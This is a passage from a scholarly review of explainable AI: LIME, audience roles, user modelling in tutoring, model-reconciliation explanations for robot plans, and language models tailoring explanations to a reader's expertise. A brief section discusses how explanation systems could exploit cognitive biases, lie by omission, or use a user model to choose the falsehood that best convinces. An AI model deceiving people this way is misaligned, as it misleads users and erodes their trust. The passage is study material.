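LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, became one of the most popular methods. It needs no access to the inside of a model and explains one answer at a time. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describe the procedure, which for a piece of text goes roughly like this:

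1. Make many altered copies of the text, for instance by deleting words.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its answers.
3. Give the copies that are most like the original the most weight.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum of the words present, to the recorded answers.
5. Print the words with the largest weights.

In its usual form, step 4 looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

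> Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

where *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy and *π*(*z*) is its similarity to the original. The result approximates the model's behaviour near this one text and may be badly wrong elsewhere.

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, applied LIME to a program that flags abusive comments. One comment grumbles that people may no longer use the word "bastard". These are the five largest of the ten weights:

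| Word | Weight | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Bastard | 0.829 | Toxic |
| perfectly | 0.030 | Toxic |
| the | 0.021 | Non-toxic |
| Where | 0.020 | Toxic |
| good | 0.016 | Non-toxic |

One word carries about 86% of the total weight, so the program's answer apparently depended on that word and hardly at all on the comment's meaning. A programmer can see this at a glance. The person who wrote the comment would get the same table and might reasonably wonder how "the" contributed to the answer.

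In medicine, the readers of an explanation differ more from one another. Weld and Bansal describe a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of dying by adding up a contribution from each feature. It had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, probably because the asthma patients in the data had received prompt and aggressive treatment, which the model had no record of. The printed explanation for one patient might include the line "asthma: lowers risk".

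A developer could take the line as a sign that the data lack something, add a feature for whether a lung specialist has recently seen the patient, and retrain the model. A doctor knows that asthma ought to make pneumonia more dangerous, and could treat the score as too low, particularly if nobody had been treating this patient's asthma. The patient can do very little with the line. Read literally, it suggests that asthma lowers their risk, and it doesn't show whether the score has affected their care, which is probably what they want to know.

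### Researchers explaining for themselves

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that the early methods suited developers best because most researchers in the field were building explanations for themselves. MYCIN's rule trace had similarly begun as a debugging command. To test their claim, Miller and colleagues reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject. Of the 17 relevant articles, 11 cited no social-science research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Of the 14 that had a method to evaluate, four used data on human behaviour. They offered this small survey only as an illustration.

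In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to set out what these researchers had been missing. He drew four main conclusions. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect the explainer to select one or two causes from many. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. And people fit their explanations to what they think the listener believes.

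Kass and Finin had argued for the first and last of these in 1988, relying mostly on philosophers. Miller could often cite experiments, but they were mainly about people explaining things to one another. He expected the findings to apply to programs too, partly because people attribute human traits to machines and so want the same kinds of explanation from them. That is plausible, but it still has to be tested on each kind of program.

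Research has also found that people tend to prefer a simple explanation to a more probable one with several parts, and that they judge a claim more likely to be true once they have read an explanation of it. A designer could use both tendencies to get people to accept a wrong answer. Weld and Bansal asked whether explanation systems should exploit such weaknesses or protect people from them.

They also wanted explanations to depend on the reader. They pointed out that a physics teacher explains things differently to students who have not learned calculus. The ideal explainer "should model the user's background over the course of many interactions". They knew that tutoring programs had contained such models for decades, but people had built those by hand for each subject, and it was unclear how to build them for a system that had to explain any machine-learning model.

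They also did not expect an accurate user model to be enough, since people would still have questions. In their imagined example, a program correctly labels a photograph as a fish. The user asks why, and LIME's answer suggests that the program may be relying on the background. The user then asks for the training pictures that most influenced the result, removes the background from the photograph and submits it again. Moore and Paris had combined a user model with follow-up questions in much the same way in 1992.

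Mueller and colleagues reviewed the older work in detail for the DARPA programme. One of them, William Clancey, had built GUIDON. Their review covers Wallis and Shortliffe's settings for expertise and detail, Kass and Finin's features of an understandable explanation, and Moore and Swartout's case for planning explanations around the user. They found that the new systems, like the first expert systems, generally ignored what their users knew and wanted, and they predicted that researchers would have to relearn many of the same lessons.

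Their evidence that user models help is less persuasive than their history. They cite a test of SHERLOCK, a program that taught fault-finding in electronic circuits. After about 25 hours of using it, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten years or more. But Gott, who ran the test, attributed the result to practice on realistic problems. SHERLOCK's model of the student may also have contributed, but the comparison does not show how much.

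By 2021, some definitions of explainability included the audience. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, defined it as giving a targeted audience insights to meet a need. Nine of the 58 papers they reviewed listed users' experience and expertise among the open problems.

### Designing for roles

The easier way to allow for different readers is to sort them by their relation to the system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues proposed six such roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018). The table applies them to a program that advises on diagnosis and treatment.

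| Role | Who it might be | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The software company and the doctors who helped it | Ways to improve the system |
| Operator | The clinician who enters the data | Assurance that they have asked the right question, and something to pass on |
| Executor | The doctor, the patient or both | Help in making a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The patient | The reason for the decision, and perhaps a way to challenge it |
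| Data-subject | Earlier patients whose records trained the system | What their data contributed |
| Examiner | A medical regulator | Evidence for an audit or investigation |

Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about who the executor was in the medical example. The doctor is responsible for the treatment, but the patient decides whether to have it. A patient can therefore be both executor and decision-subject, and may need help choosing as well as a reason for the doctor's recommendation.

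The scheme also exposes a conflict that Kass and Finin's account of good explanations leaves out. Someone refused a loan may want to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that applicants will use this knowledge to game the system. The lender might therefore not want to explain, even if it knew exactly what the applicant would understand.

In the terms of the 1980s, a role is a stereotype, and a login or job title can serve as its trigger. Often the system has no explicit stereotype, because its designers built one screen for doctors and another for patients, each with only an implicit user model. Either way, a junior doctor and a consultant would get the same explanation.

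Researchers have not agreed on how to divide the people who need explanations into roles. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found three roles in industry: people who build models, people who try to break them, and people who use their results. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, add the hospital administrator, who may need to know whether a recommendation is biased. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises such schemes for being too coarse and static, and for confusing what people know with what they need. For example, an auditor who knows little about machine learning may want the case-by-case detail that designers usually reserve for developers.

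European law also defines the audience for explanations by role. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers, the organisations that use it, clear instructions and enough information to interpret its output. For a credit-scoring system, the deployer is the bank. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output, such as a loan applicant, ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's part in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Neither article expressly requires an explanation fitted to the individual, although an applicant who could not follow the explanation might argue that it was not meaningful. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which both articles would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing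 the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products.

### Adapting to individuals

Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia tried to find out which differences between individuals matter. Their tutoring program teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which involve choosing values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. The program tracks students' clicks and compares them with rules learned from 110 earlier students. If a student resembles those who learned less, it offers a hint, such as to use the reset button less often.

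In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), Conati, Barral and colleagues added a button that lets students ask why a hint has appeared. It leads to six pages of explanation, most of them about the program's model of the student, which now needed explaining itself. One sample page shows a student who matches no higher-learning rules and matches lower-learning rules with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383, a score of about 0.31.

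They recruited 72 students, of whom 25 did well enough to receive no hints. That left 30 who could open explanations and 17 who could not. The 24 who did open them trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than the 17 without explanations, but learned about the same. Their average gains were 0.49 and 0.45 of the maximum possible improvement, a difference well within chance. Averages can hide opposite effects in different people, though, and the group had also measured 11 characteristics of each student. Three of them mattered:

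- Students low in need for cognition, the inclination to do demanding mental work, spent less time looking at the explanations.
- Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations than without, and highly conscientious students tended to learn less.
- Good readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing.

The third result makes sense, since the explanations were long. The second matters most for learning but has the weakest evidence. Conati and colleagues tested each of the 11 characteristics against learning separately, and conscientiousness had a *p*-value of 0.035. If none of the characteristics had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would be 1 − 0.965<sup>11</sup>, or about 32%.

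*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) followed this up with students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness. The 16 students in the control group had the original button. For the other 20, the first page of the explanation opened along with the hint, and anyone who tried to close it within 27 seconds got a message encouraging them to read on. The explanations had the same content in both groups.

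Students with the new version looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the control group. Their average learning gain was 0.7, compared with 0.2, a difference of almost three standard deviations. That is a surprisingly large effect for a window that opens by itself, and the study is worth repeating with more students. The message contributed little, as seven of the ten people who saw it dismissed it.

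The trial is good evidence for showing explanations to these students automatically, but much weaker evidence for personalisation, because every participant had the same profile. The new version might have helped all students, which would make information about personality unnecessary, or it might have harmed conscientious students, as the 2019 result suggests. An experiment would have to give both versions to both kinds of student to find out. Automatic display needs no user model, and Gregor and Benbasat had already recommended it for expert systems.

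It is also debatable how individual this adaptation is. The questionnaires measure each person separately, as an individual user model requires, but the trial used the scores only to identify people who were low on both traits, and gave everyone in the treatment group the same version. This is a stereotype triggered by a test score, and the researchers applied it rather than the program. The traits also don't show what a student knows, which was Kass and Finin's main concern. Bahel and colleagues cite one trial that did vary the content, in which Hostetter and colleagues gave students one-sentence explanations that appealed to either learning or efficiency, depending on the student's attitude, and found that this improved learning.

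Nimmo and colleagues doubted that such detailed personalisation was worth pursuing. They asked 149 people to check comments that their program had flagged, with LIME's weights as the explanation. They tested whether age, gender, experience with AI or any of five personality traits was related to how people used the explanations, their perceived and actual understanding of them, and their trust in the system. Only age and openness to experience were related to actual understanding. The study was larger than Conati's and was designed to detect fairly small effects.

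Its subject, however, was familiar to nearly all adults. The participants spoke fluent English and could judge for themselves whether a comment was rude. Kass and Finin had accepted that one explanation was enough where users were alike in the relevant ways, so the result fits their argument quite well. A doctor and a patient reading about pneumonia differ much more in what they know about it.

### People with and without a background in AI

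Knowledge of AI is a more obvious thing to adapt to than personality. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Everyone watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots took the same steps and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons for its actions in English, one described its actions in English without reasons, and one displayed numbers called Q-values, the program's estimates of how useful each possible action would be. The robot always took the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers determined its choices, but they did not explain why one action was better than another.

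Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, and explained their rankings. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, and the people with an AI background were more inclined to. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same experiment, reports that those without this background had a different reason: they could not follow the numbers and took this as a sign that the robot must be intelligent.

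People who know what a Q-value is can still read too much into it. A rule that gave numbers to the first group, who liked them, and English to the second would have encouraged this mistake. The experiment measured only impressions and gave participants no decisions to make with the robots' help, so it cannot show how much harm their misplaced faith would do.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did measure decisions. People made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. The suggestion came with a written explanation, a bar chart, highlighting or no explanation. The table shows how often people switched when their first choice was right and the AI was wrong, and how often they switched when their first choice was wrong and the AI was right. A dash marks a figure that the paper's discussion does not single out.

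| | No AI experience | AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| All formats, AI wrong | 40.2% | 32.3% |
| All formats, AI right | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Written explanation, AI wrong | 73.3% | – |
| Written explanation, AI right | 76.7% | 51.1% |
| Bar chart, AI wrong | – | 59.0% |
| Bar chart, AI right | 72.6% | 53.0% |

People with and without AI experience responded differently, as supporters of tailoring would expect. Written explanations were the most convincing format for people without AI experience, but convinced them almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Bar charts misled the experienced group more than any other format did. A system that learned which format each group found persuasive and used it would mostly have made people more likely to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

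Written explanations would help the inexperienced group only if the AI is accurate enough. Compared with the group's average over all formats, written explanations made them switch 25.7 percentage points more often when they should have, and 33.1 points more often when they should not have. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, written explanations improve the group's decisions only when the AI is right in more than 33.1/(25.7 + 33.1), or about 56%, of the cases where either the AI or the user is right and the other is wrong. A model of the user does not include the AI's accuracy, so it is not enough to decide whether to show this group written explanations.

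The 2025 experiment did not directly test tailoring, because it did not choose formats to suit people's backgrounds. But it and Ehsan's robot research suggest that the common shortcut of giving each group more of what it likes or believes is unsafe. The case for matching machine-learning explanations to readers still rests mainly on small trials with students, and the strongest of those varied the timing of explanations but not their content.

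## Explanation as correcting the user's model of the task, 2017–2026

LIME can list the words that most influenced a program's answer without any information about who will read the list. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a correction to a person's model of a task that makes a program's plan look right to them. Giving such an explanation requires information about that person. The paper deals with automated planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The program's model of its task covers the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, preconditions and effects of each action. The person watching also has a model of the task, usually with some mistakes in it.

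Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that can topple if it moves with its arm stretched out and its body raised. To carry a block, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the balance problem thinks tucking in the arm is unnecessary. Earlier planning programs would have shown that the plan was correct in their own model, which the researchers call a soliloquy. This person only needs to hear that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving.

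### The definition, with three users

Let *M*<sub>R</sub> be the robot's model, *M*<sub>H</sub> the robot's estimate of the user's model, and *π* the robot's plan. *C*(*π*, *M*) is the total cost of the plan's actions according to a model *M*, or infinity if the plan would fail in that model. *C*<sub>min</sub>(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan that works in *M*. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model:

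> *C*(*π*, *M*<sub>R</sub>) = *C*<sub>min</sub>(*M*<sub>R</sub>)

An explanation is a set of changes *E* that makes the plan optimal in the user's model too:

> *C*(*π*, *M*<sub>H</sub> + *E*) = *C*<sub>min</sub>(*M*<sub>H</sub> + *E*)

Each change to the user's model, *M*<sub>H</sub>, adds or removes one fact, such as a precondition or a blocked path, and must agree with the robot's model. Unlike an overlay model, *M*<sub>H</sub> can contain beliefs that contradict the system's knowledge.

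Suppose a rescue robot has to cross a damaged building. The corridor would cost 4 but is blocked. The hall costs 7 and the yard costs 9, and both are open. The robot takes the hall. Three people on the rescue team have different maps:

| User | Corridor (4) | Hall (7) | Yard (9) | Best route on their map | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Open | Open | Open | Corridor | The corridor is blocked |
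| Firefighter | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Yard | The hall is open |
| Medic | Blocked | Open | Blocked | Hall | None |

On the commander's map, the robot's plan has a cost of 7 and the best plan has a cost of 4. Once the commander knows about the corridor, the best plan also has a cost of 7. Telling the commander that the hall is open would not help, but the firefighter needs to know it. The medic is wrong about the yard but needs no explanation, because the hall is also the best route on the medic's map.

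Kass and Finin had held that a system could explain without considering the hearer, but could not reliably explain well. When explanation means correcting the user's model of the task, a true statement about the building may be an explanation for one person but not for another.

The robot could also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. It could satisfy the firefighter by going through the yard, at an extra cost of 2, but it can't satisfy the commander because the corridor is blocked.

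### How much to correct

Telling users about every difference between their model of the task and the system's always works, but many of the differences may be irrelevant to the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if no other plan looks better to the user afterwards, so the contrast class is every alternative plan. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that achieves this, but it can stop being complete if the user later learns another true fact about the task.

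For Fetch, the minimal explanation is that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves. Suppose the user then finds out that the robot must also crouch before moving. The plan is still correct, because tucking the arm also lowers the body. But the user doesn't know this, and now thinks the robot has left out a step.

A monotonic explanation avoids the problem because it stays complete no matter what further differences the user discovers. The shortest one for Fetch has two facts: moving requires crouching, and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. If the user later learns that the arm has to be tucked, the plan still looks right. Neither fact appears in the minimal explanation, so a system cannot always produce the shortest monotonic explanation by adding to the minimal one.

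The program finds a minimal explanation by trying sets of corrections to the user's model, smallest first, until one makes the plan optimal. It has to solve the planning problem again for each set. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, minimal explanations needed two or three facts and took between 12 and 127 seconds to find. Monotonic explanations needed three to five facts and took between 5 and 18 minutes. In another test, increasing the number of differences from three to ten raised the search time for one problem from 18 seconds to nearly two hours. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that finding minimal explanations is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, and computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

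### When the system does not know the user's model

In these tests, the researchers made the user's model by deleting random parts of the robot's model. A real system has no copy of the user's model, so Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) extended the method in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* to a set of possible models, one of which is the user's.

One option is to give an explanation that works for every model in the set. "The corridor is blocked and the hall is open" would work whether the commander, the firefighter or the medic is asking, or all three at once. Like a single text written for novices, it gives everyone what they need but tells most people something they already know.

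The set grows quickly, since four uncertain facts give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible models. The program avoids checking them all by using only the most restrictive model, in which every uncertain fact that might obstruct a plan does, and the most permissive, in which none does. If the robot's plan works in the first and no plan is better in the second, it is optimal in all the models between them. With 16 models, the program took 292 seconds this way, compared with 936 when it handled each model separately.

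The system can also ask the user questions. If the user already knows that a path has collapsed, the robot may not need to explain anything. But questions take up the user's time, an objection UMFE had also faced in 1985. In 19 of the 30 problems that Sreedharan and colleagues tested, the questions and the facts that followed together outnumbered the facts in the explanation that covered every possibility. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) avoids listing possible models by learning to predict how an explanation will affect the user, and *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) has the robot offer an explanation, learn from the user's reply and try again.

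### Estimating expertise from the question

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a program that estimates a user's expertise from what they ask. The program makes many simplified versions of the robot's model, each omitting certain details, and assumes that one of them matches the user's understanding.

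In their example, a Mars rover must have its battery above 75% to sample a rock, so it goes back to the lander to recharge first. An observer asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The program keeps only the simplified models in which the observer's plan would work, since someone who knew why it would fail would not have proposed it. It then looks for the least detail it can add to make the plan fail in all of those models. Here, the battery requirement is enough, so the program can leave out the rover's storage limits. An engineer might propose charging from solar cells on the way, showing that they already knew about the rover's energy needs.

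The group also demonstrated the method with a robot that puts away groceries but needs help with a jar of sugar. A naive user who asks why it needs help gets an explanation in terms of what the robot can reach. An expert who suggests a particular grip learns that gripping the jar low would make the arm hit the table.

This is a form of implicit acquisition and, like TAILOR's lists, it avoids putting everybody on one scale.

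The original method assumed that users' knowledge was incomplete but not wrong. *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) showed that the method can still refute a proposed plan when the user has false beliefs, but the explanation may be much longer and include a lot that the user already knows.

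They also ran an experiment in which 28 students played a puzzle game. The students had to turn on a switch before pushing a box to its target. They knew which moves they could try, but not the rules behind them. When a move failed, half saw an explanation with the full rules, and the other half saw a simplified version based on the failure.

| | Simplified explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
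| Average time to finish | 163.5 seconds | 200.9 seconds |
| Overall workload (higher is harder) | 8.4 | 10.1 |
| Part of the workload due to mental demand | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Leaving out detail seems to have made the game easier, although 14 people per group is a small sample. The program did not search for the simplification that best fitted each student, so the experiment is better evidence for shorter explanations than for estimating expertise.

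### Do people explain and understand this way?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a later paper with the same main title, reports two studies that used maps of a damaged building. In the first, 22 students played the robot, and each explained 12 routes to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections on it. The 12 students with no limit on length mostly marked every difference, while the 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The students could add comments, and some compared the costs of different routes. But the instructions had steered them towards correcting the map, so the study can't show that people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted.

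In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgment, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly. When the explanation was complete, the route was always optimal, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored just as well. The incomplete explanations are a better test because some showed only that a route was possible, and people usually judged these correctly too.

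Neither study tested whether a program could work out what a user knew, because the researchers supplied the faulty maps themselves. The studies also didn't compare an explanation based on the user's own map with one based on someone else's, which would have measured the benefit of the user model.

The second study did show how much avoiding explanations would raise the cost of the robot's routes. On average, the robot's best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts. Routes that already looked best on the user's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Even then, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

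### People who do not reason like planners

By the formal definition, those people needed no further explanation. The definition assumes that users can find the best plan in their own model, as the planning program can. The participants may have been unable to, or may have given up 5 points to avoid losing 20. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest relaxing the condition so that the plan only has to come within some margin of the best one. A wider margin allows for people who miss small improvements, but it doesn't help someone who can't follow a long plan. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati addressed this gap in reasoning ability by simplifying the model.

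*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with tasks that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a battery running down. No algorithm can find the optimal plan for every such task, and the work questions whether an explanation needs to show that a plan is optimal.

The definition also assumes that people add the stated facts to their model and change nothing else. In an experiment in *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (2024), participants read conflicting statements, received an explanation for the conflict, and described how they would revise the statements. About 92% of the revisions were larger than necessary. People tended to give up or alter a general rule, or several statements, when changing one particular fact would have been enough. A commander who hears that the corridor is blocked might similarly decide that the whole wing is unsafe, and then the route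 through the hall would look wrong again.

### True corrections that mislead

Because every change must agree with the robot's model, the robot cannot persuade people with statements that this model contradicts. Moore and Paris's requirement of fidelity had a similar purpose. The robot can still leave useful mistakes uncorrected. In the example, the medic still believes that the yard is blocked. That does no harm while the hall is open, but if the hall caught fire, the medic might not try the only way out.

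Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati acknowledge that a robot that asks what people know so that it can explain less could be "lying by omission". A monotonic explanation keeps later discoveries from changing the user's view of the current plan, but it can still leave out facts that matter for the next plan. A designer could reduce this danger by making the program correct any mistake in the user's understanding that affects safety, whether or not it affects the current plan.

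If designers drop the rule that changes must be true, the same search can produce lies. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a rescuer whose route makes sense to a teammate only if the teammate hears about several piles of rubble, and notes that a false statement might be shorter. Chakraborti and Kambhampati examine this use of model reconciliation formally in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*. An accurate user model would make such a system better at deceiving people, since the system could work out which falsehood would be enough to convince them.

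### Letting the user correct the robot

*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lists another common assumption, that the system's model is correct. If a robot has recorded an open microwave as closed, it will wrongly correct a user who can see that the microwave is open. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which either side can correct the other. The robot's model stays in a formal planning language, but the user can speak ordinary English, which a language model interprets.

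Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system of this kind for a robot arm on a wheelchair. It keeps no formal model of the user. When somebody asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, the question implies that they think it can. A language model picks out the action and the object, and the program then makes up to four checks:

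1. Is this a kind of object the robot knows?
2. Can the robot already do what the user wants?
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is some precondition missing, or has the robot never learned the action?

The program explains the first mismatch it finds, or tells the user that the action is possible after all. The user can then object, for instance with "But the microwave is open!", and the program changes its record. This is close to Sparck Jones's advice to rely on what users type and not guess at the rest. The risk is that the user may be the one who is mistaken.

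Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of failures due to a missing precondition, and it gave suitable advice on moving the wheelchair 78% of the time. The same language model did considerably worse with only a photograph and without the robot's records. Some errors came from the names in those records. The robot had stored a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the score on missing preconditions from 79% to 92%. The researchers used a fairly small language model that ran on a workstation beside the robot, so a larger one might make fewer mistakes. They have not yet studied whether the explanations help the people with severe motor impairments for whom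 they designed the robot.

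## Language models that adjust explanations to the reader, 2023–2026

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict what comes next in text by training on enormous amounts of it. Unlike GUMAC and PEA, they can read and write ordinary English on almost any subject, and nobody has to write passages by hand for each level of reader. A first-year medical student can now ask a chatbot why young children should not take tetracycline, mention their year, and get an answer written for that level within seconds. If the answer doesn't help, the student can say so in their own words, as Moore and Paris wanted users to be able to do.

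Tailored explanations have therefore become easy to produce, but it is harder to check whether they suit the reader and whether the program has correctly inferred who the reader is.

### Explanations for three levels of education

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models fitted their explanations to the reader's stated level of education. They had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and kept 13,392 after removing duplicates and highly specialised questions. They then asked for three answers to each question, one each for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school and graduate school. The prompt ruled out greetings and decorative wording, so that the answers would differ in content as well as style.

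People acting as educators read GPT-4's explanations for 400 of the questions and chose the level each one suited, without knowing the intended level. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing. They thought most of the explanations suited high school. For comparison, the researchers searched the web themselves for explanations of 40 questions. They took the elementary ones from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the high school ones from blogs and general websites, and the graduate ones from research papers. These were matched to their intended level 79% of the time.

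GPT-4 did change its text from level to level, as these averages for the whole collection show:

| | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Explanations of how something happens, not what it is for | 54.8% | 57.3% | 63.5% |

The changes were in the right direction but too small. On the usual interpretation of the reading-ease score, even the average explanation intended for the elementary level was at high school level.

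The last row runs against Paris's rule for TAILOR, which described the process to novices and the parts to experts. GPT-4 gave its least educated readers the fewest explanations by process and the most by purpose, such as that plants shed pollen in order to reproduce. Joshi and colleagues point out that young children often favour explanations by purpose, but these readers were meant to be adults. When a prompt names only the reader's level, the kind of information given depends on the model.

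In a second study, people with an elementary or high school education, or with graduate degrees in physics or psychology, judged explanations for themselves. Each person read an explanation at a randomly chosen level and said whether it contained a new concept. If it did not, they received the next level up. If it did, but they could not connect the concept to anything they knew, they received the next level down. An explanation counted as informative only if it contained a new concept that the reader could connect to something they knew. Physics graduates found an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of the 40 questions. Across all the groups, the explanations from the web were about 20% more informative in relative terms.

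Education is a crude stereotype for this purpose, since a physics graduate may not know why countries have flags. The comparison is also between GPT-4 and texts that researchers had picked for their fit. Above all, both studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so they do not show how well later models do this.

*Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) ran a related test in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini had to make answers steadily more advanced for a series of audiences. The text sometimes became simpler when it should have become more complex. GPT-5.1 scored 32% on changing the amount of information correctly for audiences ranging from college student to senior researcher, and 51% for audiences ranging from child to expert. GPT-5 mini scored 99% on adjusting its jargon between the lowest two levels but 69% between the highest two. Newer models still had trouble with fine distinctions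 among educated readers, although they usually wrote differently for beginners than for the next level up.

Adapting an explanation to a reader's level is different from building on what that particular reader knows. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges rated explanations by ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models averaged between 4.36 and 4.66 for adapting to the student's level, but between 3.80 and 4.14 for connecting with the student's previous knowledge, the lowest scores any of the three received.

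### Guessing expertise from wording and typing

A chatbot user seldom states a level of education, and it would say little about most questions anyway. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, estimated people's expertise afresh for each question, from how they worded it and how they typed it. The system works as follows:

1. It records every key press and release while the user types.
2. For each word, it calculates how long the user held the keys, how long they paused between keys, how fast they typed and how often they pressed backspace.
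3. It gives these figures and the question to a language model, along with ten earlier questions from the same person and that person's own rating of their expertise on each.
4. The language model chooses one of five levels, from novice to expert.
5. A second prompt asks for an answer with the detail, terms and concepts appropriate to that level.

Typing data helps indicate expertise because people tend to type familiar technical terms quickly and evenly. In one case, a self-described expert asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" about two methods of scheduling tasks on a computer. The model classified the user as a novice from the wording alone, but as an expert when it also had the typing data.

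Forty people with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business asked a chatbot 1,270 questions and rated their own expertise each time. Park and colleagues measured the average distance between the system's estimate of expertise and the user's rating, so an error of 1 means the estimate was one level off. They report that ExPerT's error was 65.7% lower than the best earlier method they tried. However, users rated themselves novices on 651 of the questions, so a program that always answered "novice" would also have beaten the earlier method. The second row of the table was calculated from the published counts.

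| Method | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Always "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing alone | 0.79 |
| Wording alone | 0.49 |
| Wording and typing (ExPerT) | 0.40 |

ExPerT does much better than a constant guess, but typing accounts for only the last 0.09. The ten earlier ratings probably matter more. In one published case, the model's stated reasons for its estimate included the user's earlier self-rating as a beginner. Accuracy also fell when the examples came from other people. ExPerT therefore relies on the kind of self-rating it is meant to replace, although it uses only ten.

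Participants in the first study also rated the answers, giving those written for their self-reported level an average of 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. Sixteen of them returned for a second study, which used GPT-5.3, a 2026 model, and covered 522 questions. They rated ordinary answers 3.59, answers written for their self-reported level 4.01, and answers written for the level ExPerT estimated 3.98. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so using ExPerT's estimate worked about as well as asking people their level.

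These results favor tailoring, but they measure satisfaction. Dhaliwal had found that the explanations people rated as more useful were not the ones that improved their judgments. Somebody who overrates their knowledge may also enjoy an answer written for experts without following all of it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings may not match real proficiency, and that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can affect typing.

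### A timed test with a personalised assistant

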